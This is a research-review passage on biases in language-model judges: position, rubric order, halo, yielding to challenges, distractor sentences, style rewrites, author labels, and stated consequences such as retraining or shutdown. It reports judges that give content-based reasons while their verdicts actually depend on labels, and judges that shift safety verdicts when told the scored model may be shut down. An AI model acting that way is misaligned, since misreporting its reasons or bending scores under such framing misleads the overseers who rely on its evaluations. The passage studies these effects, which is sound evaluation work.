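If a judge picks answer A in one order and answer B in the other, and one answer is better, exactly one verdict is right, but the verdicts alone don't show which. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with the reference labels of JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. When the order changed the verdict, the verdict from the original order was right 47–51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Verdicts that stayed the same in both orders were right 60–69% of the time, so they were more accurate but still wrong in roughly a third of cases.

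A reversal doesn't prove position bias either, since an erratic judge also reverses. Suppose a judge ignores the content and picks the first-shown answer with probability q. It reverses when it picks the first-shown answer twice or the second-shown answer twice, so

probability of reversal = q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.5 when q = 0.5 and rises towards 1 as the judge follows position more closely. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applied the formula to judges from four families of open models. Gemma reversed on 78.8% of pairs, which implies that it picked the first answer about 88% of the time whatever the answers contained. Llama reversed on 47.3% and Qwen on 42.1%. The reversal rate alone can't show whether rates below 50% come from mild position bias or ordinary noise.

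Swapping the order of two answers should reverse the verdict most often when the answers are close in quality. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points to whichever answer comes second. The swap then changes the winner only if the scores the answers deserve differ by less than 0.3. If they deserve 4.0 and 3.8, the weaker answer wins by 4.1 to 4.0 when it comes second and loses by 4.3 to 3.8 when it comes first. If they deserve 4.0 and 3.0, the better answer wins in both orders.

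Shi and colleagues found more consistency where the gap in quality was larger, but the way they measured the gap partly guarantees this. They estimated it from win rates and counted every inconsistent pair as half a win for each side, so inconsistency pulls the win rate towards 50% and makes the answers look closer in quality. On pairs without ties, consistency is always at least twice the estimated gap. They also cite better evidence from Wang and colleagues, who measured the gap with separate scores and found the same relationship. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that even when the order stayed fixed, verdicts changed most on near-ties, so noise accounts for some of the reversals on close pairs.

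*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) fitted a model of this kind to MT-Bench verdicts, with a constant for position as well as a term for the quality of each answer. The average judge favoured the second answer, with a constant of −0.165, but the standard deviation across judges was 0.337, so many leaned the other way. The data were also unbalanced, because answers from claude-v1 came second far more often than first, while llama-13b's mostly came first. In a ranking built from such data, a preference for a position looks like a difference in quality, and collecting more comparisons with the same imbalance doesn't fix this.

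Researchers disagree on what to do with reversed pairs. Shi and colleagues count them as ties. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports them separately, on the grounds that the judge could not resolve the comparison and that an average would hide this.

### The rubric, the score labels and the reference answer

A judge scoring a single answer still picks from a list of scores, even though there is no second answer to swap. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, became interested in this while using a judge on a financial-advice assistant. When they added one sample answer worth 4 points to the prompt, the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

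The standard prompt listed the rubric from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. Other versions reversed or shuffled the rubric, replaced the numerals with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v), or added a reference answer with a stated score. The table gives the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers that humans had also scored.

| Judge | Rubric from 5 to 1 | Shuffled rubric | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference worth 5 |
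|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |

Most of the changes were small. Reversing the rubric moved GPT-4o's scores by 0.29 points on average, and about a quarter of the scores changed, so the typical change was about one point. Li and colleagues did not run the standard prompt twice to see how many scores would change anyway, so some of these changes may be noise.

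These figures measure distance from the standard prompt, so they can't show which version is best. To find out, Li and colleagues compared each version with human scores on BiGGen Bench and a second dataset, FLASK. They recommend listing the rubric from 5 to 1 or using letters, avoiding a shuffled rubric, and including a full-mark reference answer where one exists.

The evidence for the four parts of this advice is uneven. Listing the rubric from 5 to 1 raised the rank correlation with human scores in eight of the ten combinations of judge and dataset, but never by more than about 0.03. Using letters raised it in five of the ten, which is no better than chance, although DeepSeek-V3 improved on both datasets. Shuffling the rubric lowered it in seven, but GPT-4o improved on both datasets.

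The case for a full-mark reference is stronger. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.57 on BiGGen Bench and 0.55 on FLASK. With a full-mark reference and a majority vote over three runs, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.63, though the vote may account for part of the gain. Adding the reference also altered more scores than any other change for four of the five judges, but a large shift isn't necessarily a fault, since a good reference is relevant information.

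When the reference was worth 1 to 4 points, by contrast, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give new answers similar scores. This looks like anchoring, though the reference's score belonged to a different answer, whereas the prior scores in metadata were for the answer being judged.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, confirmed the effect of rubric order on six open-weight judges. They rotated a five-point rubric so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge that ignored order would pick each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

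Averaging scores over ten orders, instead of using one fixed order, changed which of four candidate answers ranked first on 15–41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, because an average can separate two answers that both got a 4. Averaging improved agreement with human scores mainly for the judges with a strong lean, and three orders gave about two thirds of the gain from ten. Random orders worked as well as carefully balanced ones. This is consistent with the advice of Li and colleagues, who tested single shuffled prompts, where the effect of the order isn't averaged out.

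Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding worked examples at both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

### Scoring several qualities in one output

If a judge scores a summary for coherence and then for factual consistency in one output, it can read the coherence score when it writes the consistency score. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) examined this with models from 2023. GPT-4 scored news summaries from 1 to 10 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in one output. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

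That figure alone doesn't prove anchoring, since a judge with one overall impression of a summary would also give it similar scores on everything. A second experiment changed the order in which the criteria were scored. GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores had a rank correlation with expert scores of 0.400 when coherence came first, and 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 when it came second, third and fourth. The drop is small, but it fits the idea that earlier scores interfere with later ones.

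Xu and colleagues repeated the test on newer models by rotating the order of four or six criteria. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion, the score depended on the criterion's position in the list. The largest difference between positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B. These results show that order affects scores, but not that each score moved towards the one before it.

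Having a judge give each score in a separate call helps show how much its earlier scores contribute. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared one call with five separate calls for marking Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. It measured halo, the correlation that remains between a judge's sub-scores after a statistical model accounts for the essay's overall quality. With separate calls, the median halo across six low-cost judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo decreased for five of the six. Seeing the other scores, or producing them together, therefore accounted for about half of the halo. The rest may come from a general impression of the essay.

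Human markers show halo too. On two sets of English essays where humans and models scored the same traits, no model judge had more halo than the worse of the two trained human raters. Sunkavalli's planned comparison, which used different essays for humans and models, had suggested that models show more halo, and he considers the question open. Scoring each criterion in a separate call costs more but is now common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, has its judges score one criterion at a time to avoid halo.

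### Questioning the judge after its verdict

If judges anchored on whatever came first, they should hold on to their own first verdicts. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 100 pairs of answers. Running the same prompt again changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. The researchers then pushed the judges towards the other answer by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed, or giving an argument. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall and 74% when told that experts disagreed.

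Among pairs with a human preference label, 64% of these reversals moved away from the human preference. The judges reversed a larger share of their wrong verdicts (54%) than of their correct ones (45%), but there were more correct verdicts to reverse, since 68% of the original verdicts were correct. The judges reversed more often on pairs where they had initially disagreed (75%) than on pairs where they had agreed (43%), much as close pairs are more sensitive to order.

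In another run, the challenge favoured an answer chosen without regard to the judge's verdict, so it supported the verdict about half the time. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed. The judges chose the favoured answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request, so the challenges did not, on balance, move verdicts towards the answer they named. These figures imply that about 9% of all verdicts moved to the favoured answer and 11% moved away from it. The challenges overturned about 18% of the verdicts they opposed and about 21% of those they supported.

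That result is strange and hard to reconcile with the 49% from the main run, where every challenge opposed the verdict. The reversal rate evidently depends a lot on details of the set-up. The effects of repeated challenges also didn't accumulate. In a sequence of three, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the original after the expression of doubt, 39.0% after the appeal to experts and 18.6% after the argument, so some judges returned to their first verdict.

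Giving way to a challenge and anchoring on a prior score could have the same cause, although a judge that gives way puts too little weight on its first judgment instead of too much. In both cases, the judge may be giving too much weight to someone else's opinion in the prompt, whether it comes before or after the judge's own verdict. The strong effect of citing experts fits this explanation, as do the earlier tests in which a false note from an expert overturned correct verdicts. The run with no net pull does not fit, because the judges there seem to have treated any challenge as a sign that they had made a mistake, whichever answer it favoured.

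Neither run measures how strongly a judge sticks to its own verdict. Measuring that would require a comparison with a fresh judge that sees the same challenge before giving any verdict. If the fresh judge agreed with the challenge more often, the original judge's first verdict would be acting as a weak anchor.

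## Experiments that add irrelevant text to the work or the prompt

A more direct test of a judge is to add a sentence or paragraph irrelevant to the criterion and ask for the verdict again.

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language-model judge pick the better of two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. They added a sentence at the end of the prompt, after both answers: "Assistant A loves eating pasta, especially pasta with homemade tomato sauce."

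The added text has to be irrelevant to the criterion in the prompt, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in an angry tone, GPT-4o kept its verdict only 24% of the time. But the criterion in the prompt was helpfulness, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained one such reversal by saying that the confrontational tone might put users off, which is a defensible reason. Mentioning a fondness for pasta is a cleaner test because it has no bearing on how helpful an answer is.

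Labels that identify the work's author or the consequences of the verdict are a different case, since a judge might have some reason to use them. Instructions hidden in a document to dictate the verdict are also a separate problem, because they are a deliberate attack and call for security measures.

### A sentence about one of the answers

The pasta sentence comes from CALM, a set of tests for 12 biases in judges. Its distraction test used 439 pairs of answers from five collections of preference data, which included programming, role-play and questions that test truthfulness. Six judges, all from 2024, compared every pair twice unchanged and again with a distractor added about the better or the worse answer. The second unchanged comparison served as a baseline, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7 and some verdicts would change even without a distractor.

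| Judge | Same verdict on a plain re-run | Same verdict with the distractor | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.6% | 71.3% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 79.0% | 13.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 72.9% | 12.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 78.5% | 11.9 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 87.8% | 3.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo changed 27% of its verdicts when the prompt included the pasta distractor, but it also changed 14% when given exactly the same prompt again. The distractor therefore probably caused only about half of the changes in the first comparison.

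On average, the judges kept 77% of their verdicts when the distractor was about the better answer and 80% when it was about the worse one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern. These figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether the verdicts became less accurate. The distractor sentence also names only one answer, so the test can't separate the effect of irrelevant words from the effect of the extra mention.

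Ye and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the prompts and a list of bias definitions, and asked which biases were present. Both models identified the distraction every time. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts had still shifted, so a model that can recognize irrelevant text when asked to look for it may still be influenced by it.

### Distraction in reasoning models

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering would ignore an irrelevant sentence. It compared DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70B, a smaller reasoning model built on Llama 3.3 70B, with three models that do not reason at length. The distractor, a sentence such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend", came after the question.

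The researchers used four preference datasets of 100 pairs each and averaged the results of three runs. The sentence was about the answer the dataset marks as better in one condition and the worse answer in the other. The table gives each judge's accuracy (agreement with the dataset's labels) on Emerton-DPO, where the effect was largest.

| Judge | No distractor | Distractor about the better answer | Distractor about the worse answer |
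|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 56% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| R1-70B | 78% | 74% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 56% | 82% |

Wang and colleagues report an 18% drop in accuracy for DeepSeek-R1. This figure is relative, as accuracy fell from 68% to 56%, or 12 percentage points. R1 lost only 5 or 6 points on each of the other three preference datasets.

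In the last column, accuracy rose for four of the five judges when the hiking sentence was about the worse answer. These judges became less likely to choose whichever answer the sentence mentioned, rather than simply more erratic, so their accuracy rose or fell depending on which answer that was.

Reasoning seems to help. When the distractor was on the better answer, DeepSeek-V3 lost 30 points, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same family, lost 12. Llama 3.3 lost 20 points and the reasoning model built on it lost 4. On a second dataset, Orca-DPO, V3 lost 20 points and R1 lost 6, while Llama 3.3 lost 16 and its reasoning counterpart lost 1.

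Differences of 5 points or less in this study mean little, because accuracy varied by more than that even without added text. Wang and colleagues measured this baseline once for each bias they tested, and on Emerton-DPO it ranged from 67% to 73% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 66% to 80% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's loss of 24 points is larger than its baseline range.

One of R1's reasoning traces shows that an irrelevant sentence can do harm even after the model has flagged it. The question asked where a pear was at the beginning of a story, and the distractor said that Answer A would go hiking. R1 wrote that the sentence seemed unrelated, but then raised the possibility of a typo, focused on reconciling the sentence with the rest of the prompt, and chose Answer A, the worse answer. R1 moved towards the answer that the distractor mentioned, contrary to the average trend.

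Wang and colleagues inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek judges chose the later answer more often. The researchers suggest that reasoning models treat whatever follows such a phrase as a more considered conclusion, because their training examples usually end with the answer after a long stretch of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 reacted similarly, so the effect isn't confined to models that reason at length.

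### Why a checkable answer may protect the judge

Wang and colleagues ran the same test on questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, each with ten options and one right answer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy changed by no more than 4 points in any subject.

A likely reason is that the judge can work out the answer itself and look for the option that matches. As with position bias, a distractor changes the winner only if its effect is larger than the margin between the options. This margin is wide when the judge has calculated the answer, but when it is weighing two decent replies to an open question, the margin is narrow enough for a slight effect to change the winner.

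If this is right, a judge's ability to find the answer protects it, not the mere existence of an answer. The chemistry results fit this. DeepSeek-R1 answered 95% of the chemistry questions correctly without a distractor and gave the same answer 92% of the time with one. GPT-4o answered only 30% correctly without a distractor and changed its choice in about 60% of cases with one. The study didn't re-run the unchanged questions, and a model that is partly guessing among ten options would often change its choice anyway, so we can't attribute all of these changes to the hiking sentence.

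Preference and factual questions also differ less than the figures of 18% and 4% suggest, since only the second is in percentage points. Outside Emerton-DPO, losses were 5 or 6 points on preference questions and up to 4 points on factual ones. Without added text, R1's accuracy in chemistry varied from 76% to 95% across the paper's tests, far more than the distractor ever changed it. Choosing among ten options is also more like answering a question than grading someone else's answer.

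Ye and colleagues similarly argue that biases did less damage on their factual questions because the two answers differed more clearly in quality. In plain re-runs, judges changed at most 3% of their verdicts on the factual pairs, compared with 7% to 14% on the preference pairs, which supports the claim about quality. But the researchers did not run the distraction test on factual questions. Both answers in each factual pair were also correct by design and differed in clarity and coherence, so these pairs provide little evidence about whether checking the facts protects a judge.

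The claim that biases were weaker on the factual pairs also depends on how the effect is calculated. After subtracting the changes seen on a plain re-run, the average effect was larger on the factual pairs for four of the six judges, mainly because of the emotional rewrites. Padding the weaker answer with redundant sentences had a much smaller effect, and judges kept 88% to 98% of their verdicts. The two datasets went through mostly different bias tests, so neither average can establish whether biases were weaker on the factual pairs.

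### Changes of style, in pairs and one at a time

Tripathi and colleagues put the distractor inside the work by rewriting answers in a different style. They used three features:

- Assertiveness: a confident, authoritative tone.
- Prolixity: longer and more complicated wording.
- Sycophancy: a flattering, overly agreeable tone.

One answer in their data gave 15 for a word problem about bus passengers, where the correct answer is 38. The assertive version reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal." The rewriting instructions were to keep any errors, so that only the style would change.

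The judges were two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, and two larger ones, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers did not use GPT models as judges, partly because GPT models had written or edited the answers. For pairwise comparison, they showed each pair in both orders and combined the results, which limits the influence of position. For single-answer scoring, they used a scale from 1 to 7.

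In the first experiment, each prompt contained a question and three formatting rules, such as using bullet points or including certain keywords. The judge had to assess only formatting. The original and restyled answers both followed all three rules, which simple code could check, so the right verdict was a tie. In pairwise comparison, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases. In single-answer scoring, they gave the two versions the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. An assertive tone swayed the larger models most, while the small ones often preferred the wordy version.

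The second experiment used answers from MT-Bench. A judge first chose between two unmodified answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, and the judge chose again. A flip means the rewritten answer won. The table gives flip rates averaged over the three styles.

| Judge | Pairwise comparison | Single-answer scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
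| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

The larger judges were no more resistant than the small ones. The three styles had almost the same effect in pairwise comparison, with average flip rates between 34.9% and 35.5%, which is surprising for features as different as flattery and technical vocabulary. In all three sets of rewrites, a fairly capable model rewrote an answer that had often come from a weak one, and this may have improved the prose in ways unrelated to the intended style. The experiment did not include a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how many flips came from rewriting alone.

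Tripathi and colleagues attribute the gap between the formats to side-by-side comparison. When two answers are equally good on the criterion, style is the most visible difference left, and the judge uses it to break the tie. A judge given only one answer has nothing to compare it with.

Rounding alone would produce much the same tie rates. Suppose an assertive tone adds 0.1 points to an answer in both formats, and the judge reports whole numbers. If the scores before rounding are spread evenly, the extra 0.1 changes the reported score in about 10% of cases, and in the other 90% the judge appears unaffected. In pairwise comparison, the same 0.1 points would decide every contest between otherwise equal answers. Whole-number scoring could therefore miss an effect that pairwise comparison detects. It may also account for part of the gap in flip rates, because an answer that starts a full point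 behind needs a large increase to overtake the other.

A third experiment helps distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers wrote answers that broke one, two or all three formatting rules, and made only these faulty answers assertive. They measured how often the two larger judges rated the correct answer above the faulty one. In pairwise comparison, accuracy fell sharply when the faulty answer was assertive, especially when it broke only one or two rules. In single-answer scoring, accuracy hardly changed. If assertiveness had influenced the judges equally in both formats, accuracy should have fallen in both. Pairwise comparison therefore seems to increase the effect of the style itself, though this evidence covers only two judges and one style.

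This matters because many model rankings rely on pairwise comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues took the three lowest-ranked models in their MT-Bench data, made their answers more assertive while aiming to keep the content the same, and ranked all the models again. The three models climbed considerably in the ranking based on pairwise comparisons and moved less in the ranking based on scores for individual answers.

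Comparison's sensitivity to small differences is an advantage when the differences are real, as they were in the study of legal answers, so single-answer scoring isn't necessarily better in general. Comparison seems better suited to work that differs on the criterion, and single scores to work that may well be equal on it. The pasta and hiking tests both had judges choose between options, so their results may overstate how far the same sentences would move a single score.

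An extra answer can also act as a distractor. In a smaller test, Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. It did in 10.5% of cases for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model when the replaced answer came last, and in 17.0% and 13.5% when it came first. This test also lacked a re-run with nothing changed, so some reversals may be noise.

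### Stable averages and changed verdicts

DeepSeek-R1's results on Emerton-DPO show that average accuracy can hide the effect of a distractor. If half of the hiking sentences had been about the better answer and half about the worse one, R1's accuracy would have been (56% + 82%) / 2 = 69%, compared with 68% without any distractor. Yet R1 changed 24% of its verdicts in one condition and 17% in the other, though ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of these changes.

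In July 2026, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, reported a similar pattern in newer models. They tested question answering, not judging. Their method was as follows:

1. They took up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering academic subjects and factual recall.
2. They generated ten long passages of meaningless strings such as "qzdk" and "grfogdm", each about 21,000 characters long.
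3. Each model answered every question 20 times without a passage and 20 times with one, twice for each passage.
4. For each question, they calculated how much the share of correct answers changed.

If Δᵢ is the change for question i, the average change in accuracy over N questions is

Δ = (1/N) × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N)

Gains and losses cancel in this sum. The researchers therefore also calculated what they call instability, which ignores the direction of each change:

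instability = (1/N) × (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|)

Random variation alone makes the second figure positive, since 20 answers to a question only estimate its success rate. The researchers estimated the amount this variation adds from the answers given without a passage, then subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, it accounted for 2.2 of the original 4.6 points. The table gives the corrected results in percentage points for five models on MMLU-Pro with reasoning switched off.

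| Model | Average change in accuracy | Instability | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro didn't change, because gains on other questions offset a drop of about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average fell by 5.9 points on factual recall, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose by 8.5 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

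An added passage could cause mistakes even in simple arithmetic. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 20 when asked for 22 / 2 + 9 without a passage, but answered 19 with one. Across questions, the changes in one model had practically no correlation with those in another. A model's answers were somewhat more likely to change on questions it was already unsure about, but its uncertainty didn't predict the direction of the change. Reasoning reduced the instability without removing it, much as it reduced distraction in the judges that Wang and colleagues tested. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3.

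It is unclear whether the same figures would hold for judges, but a judge often has to solve a problem before it can mark the solution, so it could make the same errors. Among the kinds of irrelevant text that Zhang and colleagues tried on GPT-5.4, a history of other questions and answers from the same benchmark caused the most instability. This could matter in practice because a judge that marks 20 scripts in one long conversation works in similar conditions.

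To see what a stable average can conceal, take a judge that gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 800 are right. Someone adds an irrelevant paragraph to every prompt. Thirty right verdicts turn wrong and 30 wrong ones turn right:

accuracy = (800 − 30 + 30) / 1,000 = 80%

changed verdicts = (30 + 30) / 1,000 = 6%

Accuracy is exactly what it was, and 60 verdicts are different.

For a benchmark average this is mostly harmless, as long as the irrelevant text helps a model as often as it hurts it, so that the errors cancel. The developer wants to know how good a model is over 1,000 tasks, and it doesn't matter which 800 verdicts are right. But if one of two competing models usually writes in an assertive tone and the judge favours that tone, most of the flips go the same way and the comparison is biased.

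Of the 800 people whose work the judge had assessed correctly, 30, or about one in 27, now get the wrong verdict. Another 30 people benefit, which offsets these errors in the average but doesn't help the people who were misjudged. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation between runs, but it does not remove the effect of a distracting paragraph, which is in the prompt every time. To find that effect, the operator has to suspect it and run the judge again without the paragraph.

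## Experiments that tell the judge who wrote the work or what depends on the verdict

The experiments in this section keep the work the same and change only an accompanying note, such as a note that an expert wrote the answer, that the answer dates from 1950, or that low scores will get the evaluated model shut down. A judge clearly shouldn't prefer an answer because its author likes pasta, but it is harder to say what a judge should do with notes like these. They may be true, and may even be evidence of quality, but the criterion usually doesn't include them.

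### Labels for the author and the date

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by humans. The prompt labeled each text with either a source (human author, human expert, language model or unknown) or a year (2025 or 1950). The researchers then swapped the two labels and ran the judge again.

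GPT-4o picked the first explanation in 72 of 100 pairs when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and in 42 when the labels were swapped. The shift is the difference, 30 percentage points. The table gives the shift towards the first-named label in each row.

| Labels compared | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
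| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. The evidence for the lower end of that ranking is weak, because a shift of 4 points can come from as few as four changed verdicts, and four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. The larger shifts are hard to attribute to chance, and they are net figures, so the number of verdicts that changed may be higher.

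The preference for recent explanations is partly defensible, because the judges were asked about correctness and an explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date. GPT-4o also gave the date more weight for explanations than for stories, as a sensible reader might. This reasoning doesn't justify Gemini's 22-point preference for stories labelled as human-written, since Gemini could read both stories.

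### Reasons that leave out the label

The judges also gave a short reason for each verdict. They never mentioned the label in any condition, and cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

This bias is hard to detect by reading the judge's reasons. In at least 30 pairs of explanations, GPT-4o's choice of winner depended on the dates, but it gave a reason about the content every time. Those reasons are usually plausible because both answers have some merit, and with the labels swapped, GPT-4o would have praised the other answer just as plausibly. To detect the bias, an auditor has to run the same pairs again with the labels swapped or removed.

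The output format may partly explain why the judge did not mention the label more often. The judge had to give its choice before its reason, so the reason could not have led to the choice. The prompt also asked why the chosen response was better, which invites an answer about content. A judge that reasons before its verdict might mention the label more, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the hiking sentence.

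### Labels that name a model or the judge itself

Judges often give high scores to texts from their own model family, which could be because the texts are good or because the style is familiar. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a character, from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

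Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and left out two judges that hardly distinguished between selections. The researchers then labelled selections, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own, whichever model had made it.

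All ten judges moved in this direction, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 scored selections labelled as its own 0.28 points higher than when they were unlabelled, and scored the others almost the same. GPT-5.5 left the scores of its own selections almost unchanged and lowered the others by 0.34. In a repeat with research proposals rated from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so the label doesn't simply make judges more generous.

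The effect is weaker and less regular when the label is only a name. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. Only the file name changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude" or "Document_from_Chen". Each judge scored every combination of document and name 152 times. On average, GPT scored documents named after a language model 0.09 points lower than the others and Gemini scored them 0.20 points lower, while Claude scored them 0.12 points higher.

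Some single documents showed larger effects than these averages. Gemini scored "Chen" 0.05 points below "Sergey" on average, but 0.24 above on an exam answer and 0.35 below on a book extract. When the file name credited a rival model, Claude raised its score for an article on chess by 0.77 points and lowered its score for a teaching assignment by 0.11. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added meaningless text to questions.

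Popov repeated the test on 90 texts written by language models. This time all three judges scored texts higher under human names than under model names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. About 63% of the variation due to labels was consistent across texts for GPT and Gemini, but only 18% was for Claude, so correcting for Claude's average bias would leave most of that variation in place.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that human and AI evaluators also favor human authorship when judging literary style. The AI evaluators' preference persisted when the labels were "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human".

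### The same statement from different people

*Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) rated their agreement with each statement from 0% to 100%. Each model rated every statement once with no source and once with each of nine attributions, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

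When no source was given, average agreement was usually above 90%, whichever model had written the statement. Attributing the statements to "a person" or to a language model changed the averages by less than one point. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Compared with the version without a source, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. On international politics, agreement fell 14.2 points for Grok 2, 2.6 for o3-mini and 4.5 for Mistral, though Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

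Here the written reasons did show the influence of the stated author. DeepSeek Reasoner gave 85% to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it came from "a person", and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its written reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 went from 95% to 0% on a statement in favour of public healthcare when the author was described as American, on the grounds that the statement did not match the American system.

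Germani and Spitale argue that this is not hostility to Chinese people. The models seem to have judged whether such a person would say this instead of whether they agreed with it. That explanation also fits the American example, and it may also explain why the models' stated reasons mention the source here but not in *The Silent Judge*. An answer about what someone of a given nationality would say is hard to explain without mentioning the nationality, whereas a slight preference between two decent stories can always be attributed to the prose.

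### Telling the judge what depends on its verdict

A note about consequences contains no information about the work at all. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, collected 1,520 responses to prompts from MT-Bench and from HarmBench and WildGuard, two sets of prompts that test whether models give harmful answers. Some responses were safe, some were borderline, some were refusals and some were openly harmful. Three judges labelled each one safe or unsafe under four conditions:

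- No stated consequence.
- Retraining: models with consistently low scores will have to be retrained.
- Shutdown: models with consistently low safety scores will be permanently withdrawn.
- Wider release: models with consistently high safety scores will go to millions of users.

The judges' verdicts changed most on the borderline responses. One of these responses correctly described which household chemicals react to give off toxic vapour, but left out the safety advice. The table shows the percentage of borderline responses that each judge called unsafe.

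| Judge and benchmark | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
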